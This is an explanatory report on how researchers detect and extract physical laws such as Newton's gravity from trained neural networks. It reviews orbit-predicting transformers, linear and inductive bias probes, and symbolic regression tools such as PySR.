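# Extracting understandable physical laws from trained neural networks

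## What does it mean for a network to have learned a physical law?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets from examples. Trained networks can forecast the motion of planets and pendulums very accurately, but nobody can tell by looking at the numbers what rule, if any, produces the forecasts. Researchers working across physics and computer science have been trying to find out whether a trained network contains something like a physical law and, if it does, to write the law down in a form that people can check and use. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as translating what a machine has learned into language that humans understand.

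In this report, a physical law is a compact rule that relates measurable quantities and holds across many situations, such as F = ma. A principle is a law together with the concepts and reasoning that let a person apply it to new cases. Most of the early work uses Newtonian mechanics as a test case because physicists already know the correct laws and can compare them with what comes out of the network.

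### A network as an adjustable function

Mathematically, a network is a function. A list of numbers goes in and another list comes out. For a planet, the input might be its last few positions and the output its next one. In between, the program passes the list through a series of layers, and each layer does the same simple thing:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights that multiplies it, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Without σ, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The list h that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activations.

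Training begins with random parameters. The computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. A slight change to a parameter changes the output only slightly, so the computer can always measure whether the result is better or worse, whereas changing a random letter in an ordinary program will probably make it crash. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who moved into machine learning, argued in a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark: AI and Physics*, that the power of networks comes from this smoothness.

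Every parameter of a trained network can be inspected, but the parameters explain almost nothing. In *AI for physics & physics for AI*, a talk at MIT, Tegmark (2020) showed a network that his group had trained to play an Atari game. The group knew the exact value of all 867,488 parameters, but Tegmark called them "completely useless as an explanation".

Some of a network's intermediate computations may nonetheless be meaningful. A latent variable is a quantity that the network computes internally and that is not in its input. A network given only positions might compute velocities, which would be encouraging because position and velocity are the state variables of a moving body, the smallest set of quantities that determines what the system will do next once the masses and forces are given. A network has a world model if it tracks a system's state and applies the system's rules, rather than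 only being good at predicting the next output.

Training data never force a network to learn a physical law. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, including points recorded along an orbit. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of solution it tends to reach when the data allow several, and it depends on the network's design and the training procedure. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the usual result is a patchwork of locally reliable regularities combined into one large function. A version of the paper's orbit model that worked in orbital elements (the few numbers that fix an ellipse's size, shape and orientation) tracked orbits more robustly, but its designers had built Kepler's ellipse into it by hand.

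### Kepler's rules and Newton's law

According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022), Johannes Kepler spent four years on the orbit of Mars and considered dozens of other egg-like shapes before he settled on an ellipse. He eventually arrived at three rules. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its mean distance r from the Sun.

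Newton's account, published in the *Principia* of 1687, rests on two formulas:

F = ma

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A force F gives a body of mass m an acceleration a, and any two masses attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance between them. G is a constant of nature. Kepler's third rule follows in two lines, at least for a circular orbit. A body on a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². If the pull of a central mass M supplies that acceleration, then

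GMm / r² = m · 4π²r / T², and so T² = (4π² / GM) · r³

The orbiting body's mass m cancels out, and we can now see that Kepler's constant of proportionality depends on the mass at the centre. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, the same formula gives the periods of Jupiter's moons.

It also reaches down to the ground. An apple near the Earth's surface accelerates at 9.81 m/s². The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens as the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth 60² = 3,600 times more slowly:

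9.81 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 m/s²

The Moon's acceleration can also be calculated independently from its orbit. With r equal to 60 times 6,371 km and T equal to 27.32 days, 4π²r/T² also comes to 0.0027 m/s², and the two values agree to within one per cent. NASA's teaching page *Newton's theory of "Universal Gravitation"* calculates the period from the acceleration instead, and predicts a month of 27.15 days. Part of the shortfall comes from rounding π²/9.81 to 1; without that rounding, the prediction is 27.24 days. According to Ohio State University's astronomy notes, the Moon moves about a kilometre along its path each second and falls 1.36 millimetres towards the Earth, just enough to keep it on its circle. In the same time, a body near the ground falls 4.9 metres, the figure that Dhillon uses in *Newton's law of gravitation*.

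The calculation assumes that the Earth pulls as if all its mass were at its centre. This is far from obvious for an object near the surface, because most of the planet's mass is not directly below it. Newton did not trust the result until he had proved the assumption.

So Newton's law covers both the apple and the Moon, while Kepler's rules don't apply to apples. Newton's law also helps explain why planets depart from Kepler's ellipses. Because the planets pull on one another, Newton wrote, they "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*). Someone who had only the ellipse would know only that the prediction was wrong. Under Newton's law, a planet alone with a fixed Sun would trace an exact ellipse, so any departure is evidence of some further force that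 astronomers can look for.

### Predicting without a law

The history of astronomy gives a good reason not to infer a law from accurate predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton knew seven ways of calculating planetary orbits by 1680. Kepler's could misplace a planet by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width, and the others were about as accurate. Only two of the seven used the equal-areas rule; several replaced it with unrelated geometric constructions. Astronomers could not tell from accuracy on the available observations which method, if any, was right. Similarly, a network trained on planetary positions might have learned only another way to calculate them, not a physical law.

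Newton's work on fluid resistance shows how easily a fit can pass for a law. In the *Principia*, he treated the resistance of air and water as a sum of terms in powers of the speed, one of them due purely to the fluid's inertia. He dropped spheres through water and from the dome of St Paul's, got excellent data, and found that the force varied roughly as the square of the speed. But the effects of viscosity and inertia can't be separated and added, so no formula of this kind is adequate. The encyclopedia calls this part of the book "merely a curve-fit". It was a dead end, while the theory of gravity in the same book led to two centuries of discoveries.

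Something similar can happen in a modern network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) predicted planetary paths accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), people hope that such models will go beyond predicting what happens next, as Kepler did, and find the simple mechanism that determines why it happens, as Newton did.

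A network that has learned the law should predict correctly when someone doubles a distance, changes a mass or adds a third body, and it should do so because one compact rule inside it handles all of these cases. The second condition matters because a large enough patchwork of separate rules could pass any finite list of tests, but would fail on some case that nobody had thought to include. This is why much of the research examines a network's internal workings as well as its predictions.

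### Detect, extract, test, teach

Getting from a trained network to something a student could learn involves four tasks, and they come in a natural order.

Someone must first establish that the network holds a law. A common tool is the linear probe, a linear fit that tests whether a quantity such as force can be read from the network's activations. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying a law from discovering one, and the difference is large in practice. Anyone who suspects that a network computes Newton's force can check for that force, but there is no such candidate when nobody understands the system.

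The next step is to extract the law as a formula, usually by symbolic regression. This method searches for a formula that fits the data, choosing its form as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression finds only the constants in a form that a person has chosen, such as a and b in y = ax + b. When researchers apply symbolic regression to the inputs and outputs of part of a trained network, they call it symbolic distillation.

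Testing the formula involves two questions that are easily confused: whether it matches what the network computes, and whether it is true of the world. A formula that matches the network is faithful, even if it is false. If the network has learned an incorrect law of gravity, a faithful formula will be wrong about planets. A formula can also differ from the network and describe the world better. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) describes a formula that fitted the training data somewhat worse than the network it came from, but fitted unfamiliar data much better.

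Finally, someone has to teach the law to other people. F = G m₁m₂/r² is useful only to a person who understands mass and force, and who can then apply it to both a falling apple and the Moon without help. Tegmark is interested in this partly for safety reasons. He wants people to be able to trust a system because they understand it, much as engineers trust a rocket because they understand Newton's laws.

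### From searching data to reading networks

Researchers searched for formulas directly in data before they tried to extract them from trained networks. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, filmed simple laboratory devices, including gliders on an air track, a pendulum and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, whose motion can be chaotic). They turned the films into tables of positions, velocities and accelerations. Their program built random formulas from arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the measured variables. It kept the formulas that did best, recombined and altered them, and repeated this many times.

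They were after conserved quantities, such as energy, and these pose an awkward problem. The expression sin²x + cos²x is perfectly constant for every system in the universe, and it is worthless. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a candidate to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². If E stays constant along the motion, calculus gives

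dv/dx = −(∂E/∂x) / (∂E/∂v) = −kx / mv

and the program can compare that slope with the one in the data. For sin²x + cos²x both derivatives are zero, so the expression predicts no slope at all and drops out of the running.

For each device, the program returned about ten formulas, each the most accurate at its length, and the researchers picked one by eye. Accuracy tended to jump at a certain length and barely improve after that. In all their experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact law. On 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for the simplest oscillator and about 30 hours for the double pendulum. When the researchers seeded the double-pendulum search with terms from simpler systems, the time fell from 30–40 hours to 7 or 8.

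Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, disputed the claim that the scoring rule contained no assumptions about physical laws. *Science*, which had published the original article, rejected their comment. Schmidt and Lipson's own results show that the choice of data provided some human guidance. The pendulum search returned the equation of a circle when given only positions, energy laws when given velocities, and Newton's second law when given accelerations. Given only fast, chaotic swings, the double-pendulum search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which holds approximately when the motion is violent enough for gravity to be negligible. It found the exact energy law only when given both fast and slow swings. Even when the formulas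 were correct, the researchers still had the work of "giving words to their meaning", since a fitted constant may combine several masses and lengths without showing which ones.

A more basic obstacle is the number of possible formulas, which grows exponentially with their length. Between 2019 and 2020, several researchers found that it helps to train a network first and then extract the formula from it. One advantage is that a trained network gives an output for any input, including inputs that nobody measured. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) used this to break problems into pieces. In Tegmark's example, the program receives a table of numbers generated from Newton's law of gravity, with nine input variables (G, two masses and six coordinates). By testing the network, the program finds that only the differences between coordinates matter, so it can remove columns from the table.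 It also finds that the remaining function splits into factors, which it can solve one at a time. The program recovered all 100 formulas in a test set from the Feynman lectures, compared with 71 for the commercial program that grew out of Lipson's work.

In that case, the network was only a means of obtaining a table of numbers. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the motion of simulated bodies. They then recovered the force law by running symbolic regression on the part of the network that computes how each body affects another. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied this approach to the real solar system. It argues that a formula is worth finding even when the network already predicts well, because the network is accurate only for inputs like its training data, while a correct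 law of gravity also applies to a galaxy.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark compares the two steps with the life of Galileo. He guesses that Galileo, as a small boy, could catch an apple his father threw because the network in his brain had learned to predict its path. A dog can do the same with a tennis ball. Years later, Galileo described the path as a parabola. This description was simpler and more accurate than the skill, and he could explain it to other people.

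The comparison illustrates the difference between a skill and a formula well, but it assumes that the boy's brain already contained the parabola in some form, which it may not have. A child who runs so that the apple keeps rising at a steady rate in his field of view will reach the right place without predicting its path, and a search of his brain for a parabola would find none.

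## How can one tell whether a network holds Newton's law or only predicts well?

Researchers can inspect, retrain and test a network as often as they like, and their usual test case is planetary motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT, reports the best-known negative result, a transformer that predicted orbits accurately but implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford traced the failure to the network's design and modified it so that the network represented gravitational force internally. The same month, another group argued that this kind of network had represented the force all along, and that Vafa's test had erased it.

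### An accurate predictor of orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. For each system they recorded the positions of all the bodies 1,000 times, at intervals of a week in half of the systems and six months in the other half. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer reads and predicts. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict each position from the ones before it.

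Researchers usually score such predictions with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. The transformer scored above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. But a planet doesn't move far between observations, so a program that repeated the planet's last position would score about 0.998, going by the paper's error figures. The comparison with that program is better evidence of the transformer's accuracy than the score is. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the program's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

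The researchers simulated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation for each planet, so every planet in the training data followed an exact ellipse around its star. A network could therefore have achieved a perfect score by learning only Kepler's rules, and nothing in the training rewarded it for also learning Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa's group examined what the network learned easily, rather than looking inside it for the law. Someone who thinks about orbits in terms of positions, velocities and masses will use those quantities in a new problem. If they see a few values of an unfamiliar quantity, they will expect two planets in almost the same state to have almost the same value. The group's inductive bias probe tests whether a network generalises in this way.

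The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two for their relative position, two for their relative velocity and two for their masses.

1. Invent a quantity y that is a random linear function of the six numbers, and calculate it for 100 sequences of positions.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and fine-tune it on these 100 examples, which means continuing the training on the new task with all the parameters free to change.
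3. Do this for 100 different quantities, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same 2,000 new inputs, and measure how far apart their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions.

If m₁, m₂, … m₁₀₀ are the fine-tuned copies, the similarity between two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −(1/100) Σ [mₖ(x) − mₖ(x′)]²

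It reaches its maximum, zero, when every copy gives the two inputs the same value. The researchers compare the network with the oracle rather than with a correct answer because 100 examples don't determine what the invented quantity should be elsewhere. Several ways of extending it are consistent with Newton's mechanics, but all of them treat similar states similarly, as does the oracle.

The network's distances should fall on a 45-degree line when plotted against the oracle's, but they were far from it. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

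The same test on the board game Othello suggests a reason. The input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board, so different orders of play can lead to the same state. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always predicted legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards identically, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. Training to predict the next move had rewarded only distinctions that affected the next move. Something similar may have happened with the orbit network, since many facts about a solar system don't affect where a planet goes next.

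The probe measures something of practical value, at least in Othello. Networks with better scores also did better after fine-tuning on other questions about the board, such as which player had more tiles. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on gravity directly. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The force always points at the Sun, but the force vectors the network predicted at the remaining points were badly off. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar known states did well.

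They then fine-tuned the network on 9,000 simulated systems to predict the size of the force. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples, which they call galaxies, using the two masses and the distance as variables. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula that best matched the network |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
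| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

From the oracle's answers, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

The researchers conclude that the network constructs a different law for each sample. This probably reads too much into the formulas. According to the paper's appendix, the five galaxies are random draws of 1,000 points each from one test set, and the answers all come from one fine-tuned network, which is a single function. If five searches for a short description of that function return unrelated results, the most likely explanation is that it has no good short description and the search was fitting noise. For example, the formula for Galaxy 2 includes cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it never exceeds 0.001 in the simulation,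 so this expression is effectively a constant, 0.54, for every planet. The results are evidence that the search had no law to find, rather than that the network holds five false laws, but they still count against the network because one that applied Newton's law would have a short description.

A more serious objection is that the task may have been impossible. When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass cancels out of the equations of motion, so positions alone reveal almost nothing about it. A network could therefore hold Newton's law and still get the size of the force wrong. The experimenters partly allowed for this by adding two known forces from each test system to the fine-tuning data, after which only the distance varied within each system. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both bodies visibly move and the ratio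 of their distances from the common centre gives the ratio of their masses. This network also did poorly on the bias probe and yielded the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing mass doesn't explain the failure.

General-purpose chatbots did no better in a small test. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in mid-2025, the 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, but most of their estimates of the force at the remaining points were poor.

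### What the network's design left out

Graph networks, which assume that bodies act on each other in pairs, have recovered gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton*, by Ziming Liu and colleagues at Stanford, examines how much weaker the assumptions could be. They identify three that Vafa's transformer lacked, which they call spatial smoothness, spatial stability and temporal locality.

Spatial smoothness means that the network should represent nearby points similarly. Dividing positions into bins removes this similarity at the start of training, because a transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers, here 768 numbers long, and the lists start out random. Two adjacent bins initially have no more in common than two at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from examples.

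To find out how well it had done so, the Stanford group applied a linear probe to the trained network that Vafa's group had released. The probe fits weights w and a constant b such that

q ≈ w · h + b

where h is a list of numbers from inside the network and q is a known quantity, in this case the true coordinate. The network itself does not change. Only w and b do, and because the fit is so simple, it can't do much of the work itself. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Seen through this map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because nobody can compute a force that depends on distance without knowing where things are.

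That may be too strong. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had good information about position in some form. The probe examined only the lists that represent the bins, and later layers may have cleaned them up. The authors accept that the map could be stored in a way that no linear fit can read. What they do show is that a good linear map is available at other settings. In small experiments on sine waves, the error in the map followed

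1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Longer lists of numbers barely helped. Fewer bins helped a great deal, but they also blur the predictions. The simplest remedy is to do without bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

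Vafa's group had tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues think the reason was a lack of spatial stability. To forecast an orbit, a network uses each prediction as part of the input for the next, so small errors build up. In Liu's first attempts with ordinary numbers, the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction is rounded to one of the allowed values. Liu's group added random noise to the past positions during training, which forced the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers did better than bins for every quantity of training data the group tried. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, as in Vafa's experiment.

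These two repairs improved the network's predictions but did not make it Newtonian. To achieve that, the group had to restrict the network to using only a small part of the orbit.

### Why two positions favour Newton

Temporal locality means that the next state depends only on the immediate past. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough. To see why, write a planet's position r one short time step dt ahead and one step back, in terms of its present velocity v and acceleration a:

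r(t + dt) ≈ r(t) + v dt + ½ a dt²

r(t − dt) ≈ r(t) − v dt + ½ a dt²

Adding the two lines removes the velocity:

r(t + dt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − dt) + a dt²

The terms 2r(t) − r(t − dt) move the planet straight ahead at its current speed, and any network can learn them easily because they only involve doubling and subtracting. The only difficult term is a dt², where a is the acceleration. By Newton's law, a has size GM/r² and points at the Sun, so this term is the force per unit mass multiplied by the constant dt².

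The Stanford simulations used GM = 1 and dt = 0.2. At a distance of 1, the acceleration is 1 and the last term has size 0.2² = 0.04. A planet on a circular orbit at that distance covers about 0.2 in one step, so gravity accounts for a fifth of the movement, far too much for an accurate predictor to ignore. The terms left out of the formula come to only about 0.0001. (The formula does break down close to the Sun. The most elongated of the small orbits in the data come within 0.1 of it, where a dt² would be 4, and there the network has to do something more complicated.)

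A network given only the last two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force. One given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along the curve, as Kepler would have done. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths (the number of past positions a network can use). They then used linear probes to look for the size of the force and its two components, as well as the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that encodes its elongation and orientation.

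| What the probe looked for | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much of the variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999. As the context grew, the force gradually became harder to read from the network, while the ellipse became easier to read.

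The networks with long contexts also predicted better. The formula above uses only the last two positions, so any error in them passes directly into the prediction. If each position has an independent error of size ε, the prediction is off by about 2.2ε, and the error grows with every step. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out most of the errors. Liu's group knew that two positions were the right number because they knew Newton's law. A researcher looking for an unknown law would probably choose the context length that gave the best predictions, which here would have produced a network that fits Kepler's ellipses instead of one that uses Newton's law.

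The repaired network also had an easier problem than Vafa's. All of its orbits went around the same Sun, with GM fixed at 1, so the force depended only on position. In Vafa's simulations the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, so a network would need at least three positions to work out the previous acceleration and, from that, the star's pull. The Stanford result therefore covers how gravity weakens with distance, but not how it depends on mass.

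The same arithmetic suggests another reason why computing forces would have been of little use to Vafa's transformer. Each of its bins was 100/7,000 = 0.0143 AU wide. For the Earth, observed once a week, a dt² is 0.0145 AU, or almost exactly one bin. For Jupiter, 5.2 times as far from the Sun, it is 27 times smaller. Rounding to the nearest bin can shift each position by up to half a bin, so in much of the weekly data the effect of gravity over a single step was too small to see. The network could detect it only by comparing positions many steps apart, and fitting a curve is the natural way to do that.

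### What a linear probe can show

A high score on a linear probe shows that a quantity is present in a network in a form that is easy to read. It doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, and for the force there is a particular reason to be careful. Rearranging the two-position formula gives

a ≈ [r(t + dt) − 2r(t) + r(t − dt)] / dt²

The right-hand side is a linear combination of three positions, two of which are the network's inputs and the third its prediction. If some layer holds all three accurately, a linear probe can compute the two components of the force by itself, even if the network arrived at its prediction in some other way. So a good reading of the components follows almost automatically from good predictions. Liu's group could also read the size of the force, which is better evidence because it isn't a linear combination of positions.

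When every orbit has the same GM, two exact positions determine the whole ellipse, and the ellipse together with the planet's place on it determines the force. Each description can be calculated from the other, so the network has the information for both. The probes distinguish them only by how directly they appear in the activations. The scores in the table are the best from any layer.

To show that a network uses the force, one has to change the network's internal value for it and check whether the prediction changes. In the two-position network at a distance of 1, doubling that value should move the next predicted position 0.04 closer to the Sun. If the prediction didn't move, either the network computes the force without using it, or the probe found something that only correlates with the force. The Stanford paper reports no such test. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI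 and physics, describes work on transformers trained on oscillators that requires evidence from both correlation and intervention, with two criteria for each.

A probe can also verify only a law that someone already suspects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found force because they looked for it. Other recent checks have the same limitation. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a predictive model trained on simulated orbits whose internal frequencies fell with the size of the orbit as a power of −1.4991, where Kepler's third law requires −1.5. The agreement is very close, but the researchers had to know which two quantities to compare. And any model that correctly predicts the timing of orbits must have frequencies that obey the third law, so the result is weak evidence that the model holds anything deeper.

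The inductive bias probe avoids some of these problems, because it tests how a network uses what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different descriptions of a system may be readable from the same activations, and a linear probe can't show which one the network relies on. But their method also needs a candidate world model, and its result depends on the tasks. In the orbit experiment, the invented quantities were linear in position, velocity and mass. A network that stored each orbit as an ellipse would hold an exact and compact description of it, yet might do badly on these tasks, since position and velocity are complicated functions of an ellipse's axes and orientation. The Stanford group's findings in networks with long contexts make this a real possibility. A poor score therefore shows that a network doesn't generalise in Newton's terms, but it doesn't establish the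 suggestion by Vafa's group that the network has only piecemeal rules of thumb. Nobody seems to have looked for ellipses in their transformer.

### Did the test destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning may damage what the experimenter wants to measure, because it changes the network's parameters. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the network with its parameters frozen. They used 50 test sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data.

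| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The comparison with raw positions shows that the probe wasn't computing force by itself and that the network had computed something useful about it. Internò and colleagues then looked at what fine-tuning had changed. In the deeper layers, the planet's speed had become harder to read, and so had its distance from the star, which a network needs to express an inverse-square law. Mass was no harder to read than before. They attribute the change to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that with so little variety, the network could reduce its error by dropping quantities that it would need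 elsewhere.

They also found the opposite error. On simulated supernovae, their networks predicted badly, and a frozen probe for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, because fine-tuning had taught the network the answer during the test.

This is good evidence that a fine-tuned network is a poor guide to what the original network contained, but weaker evidence that the original contained Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well short of the 0.999 in the Stanford network, and the force was wrong by a quarter on average. The researchers also chose which layer to probe by its performance on the test sets, which inflates the score a little. The formula they extracted has the form F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r². This is a different law from Newton's, which multiplies 1/r² by the masses instead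 of adding a term to it, although the researchers describe 1/r² as the recovered law and the leftover term P as noise.

The comparison may also have been unfair to fine-tuning. The settings listed in the paper include a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.001, whereas Vafa's group had tried rates up to 0.0005 for the force vectors and settled on 0.0002. Larger adjustments are more likely to disrupt what a network has already learned, so the higher rate may have caused some of the damage.

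Internò's group measures what a network contains, while Vafa's measures what it uses when it learns something new. A network can contain a rough version of the force without using it when trained on a force problem. The contents matter more to a physicist who wants to extract a law, but behaviour under fine-tuning matters more to a company that will fine-tune a model for new tasks, even if fine-tuning is destructive.

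### The missing experiment

The obvious next step would be to run Vafa's inductive bias probe on the Stanford networks, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Liu's group used only linear probes. Internò's group discussed the Stanford results but tested standard networks.

The nearest attempt is *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, by Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026). They kept Vafa's bins and long context, and tried to improve the transformer by adding physical structure to its training. They then fine-tuned each version on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The best version averaged 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain transformer. It worked with positions relative to the star, and its training also encouraged the internal description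 of each body to change in step with the body's movement. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, this version still did better, scoring 0.413 to the plain transformer's 0.271.

Even the best of these scores is low. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, yet the correct answer is just the direction from the planet to the star, and the network receives both positions. Finding it requires no knowledge of masses or the inverse-square law. A transformer of this size does poorly on this task, which fits Liu's diagnosis that bins leave a network with a poor representation of space. The force results come from a single training run, though, so the exact ranking of the versions may not hold in others. In Christou and colleagues' tests too, the version with the most accurate orbits in the standard forecasting test was not the one that learned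 forces best.

Applying the bias probe to the two-position network would require an untrained network for comparison, such as Vafa's group used for Othello. The two positions in the network's input give the planet's location and, by subtraction, roughly its velocity. When every star has the same mass, location and velocity are the whole state. The probe's invented quantities would then be almost linear functions of the input, and even an untrained network might learn them from 100 examples, so a good score alone would prove nothing.

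A harder version would fine-tune both networks on a few forces measured at some distances from the Sun and test them at other distances. If the trained network computes an inverse-square force, those few examples should be enough for it to predict the forces at the other distances. The untrained network would have to learn how force varies with distance from the examples alone.

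## How is a formula taken out of a trained network?

A linear probe can find the force in a network's activations only when researchers already have a formula for the force. To get a formula from the network, they treat one part of it as an unknown function, record that part's inputs and outputs, and use symbolic regression to look for a short expression that computes the outputs from the inputs. This works best when the network's design keeps that function simple. For forces, the most successful design has been the graph network, which applies a function to each pair of bodies and adds up the results.

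### Searching over formulas

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and each branching point is an operation on the branches below it. The tree for Gm₁m₂/r² has a division at the top, with G × m₁ × m₂ on one side and r × r on the other. The program changes formulas by mutation and crossover. A mutation alters a single point in the tree. For example, replacing the leaf r with r × r turns m₁m₂/r into m₁m₂/r². A crossover swaps branches between two formulas, so the program could swap the 5 in 5/r² for the branch m₁m₂ from another formula.

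Much of the recent work uses PySR, an open-source program by the physicist Miles Cranmer. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe its search:

1. Create several separate populations of formulas.
2. Pick a few formulas at random from one population, usually two, and compare their fitness, which combines accuracy and shortness. The fittest one usually wins, but not always.
3. Copy the winner and mutate the copy, or cross it with the runner-up.
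4. Keep or reject the new formula, with a probability that depends on its fitness.
5. After a round of such contests, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and adjust their constants.
6. From time to time, move formulas between populations.

The program has to adjust a formula's constants because even a correct form can fit the data badly with the wrong ones. For example, c·m₁m₂/r² is the correct form for gravity, but with a poor value of c it fits worse than many wrong formulas. Finding c is easier than finding the form, because the error changes smoothly with c and the program can improve c in small steps, as in training a network. A sum can't be changed gradually into a product, so the program has to find the form by trial and error.

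A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each length. It then scores each formula on this list against the next shorter one:

score = ln(error of the shorter formula / error of this formula) / (difference in length)

A formula's length is the number of nodes in its tree, although users can make some operations, such as exponentials, count for more. The highest-scoring formula is the one that gains the most accuracy per added symbol. This score automates the judgment that Schmidt and Lipson made by eye.

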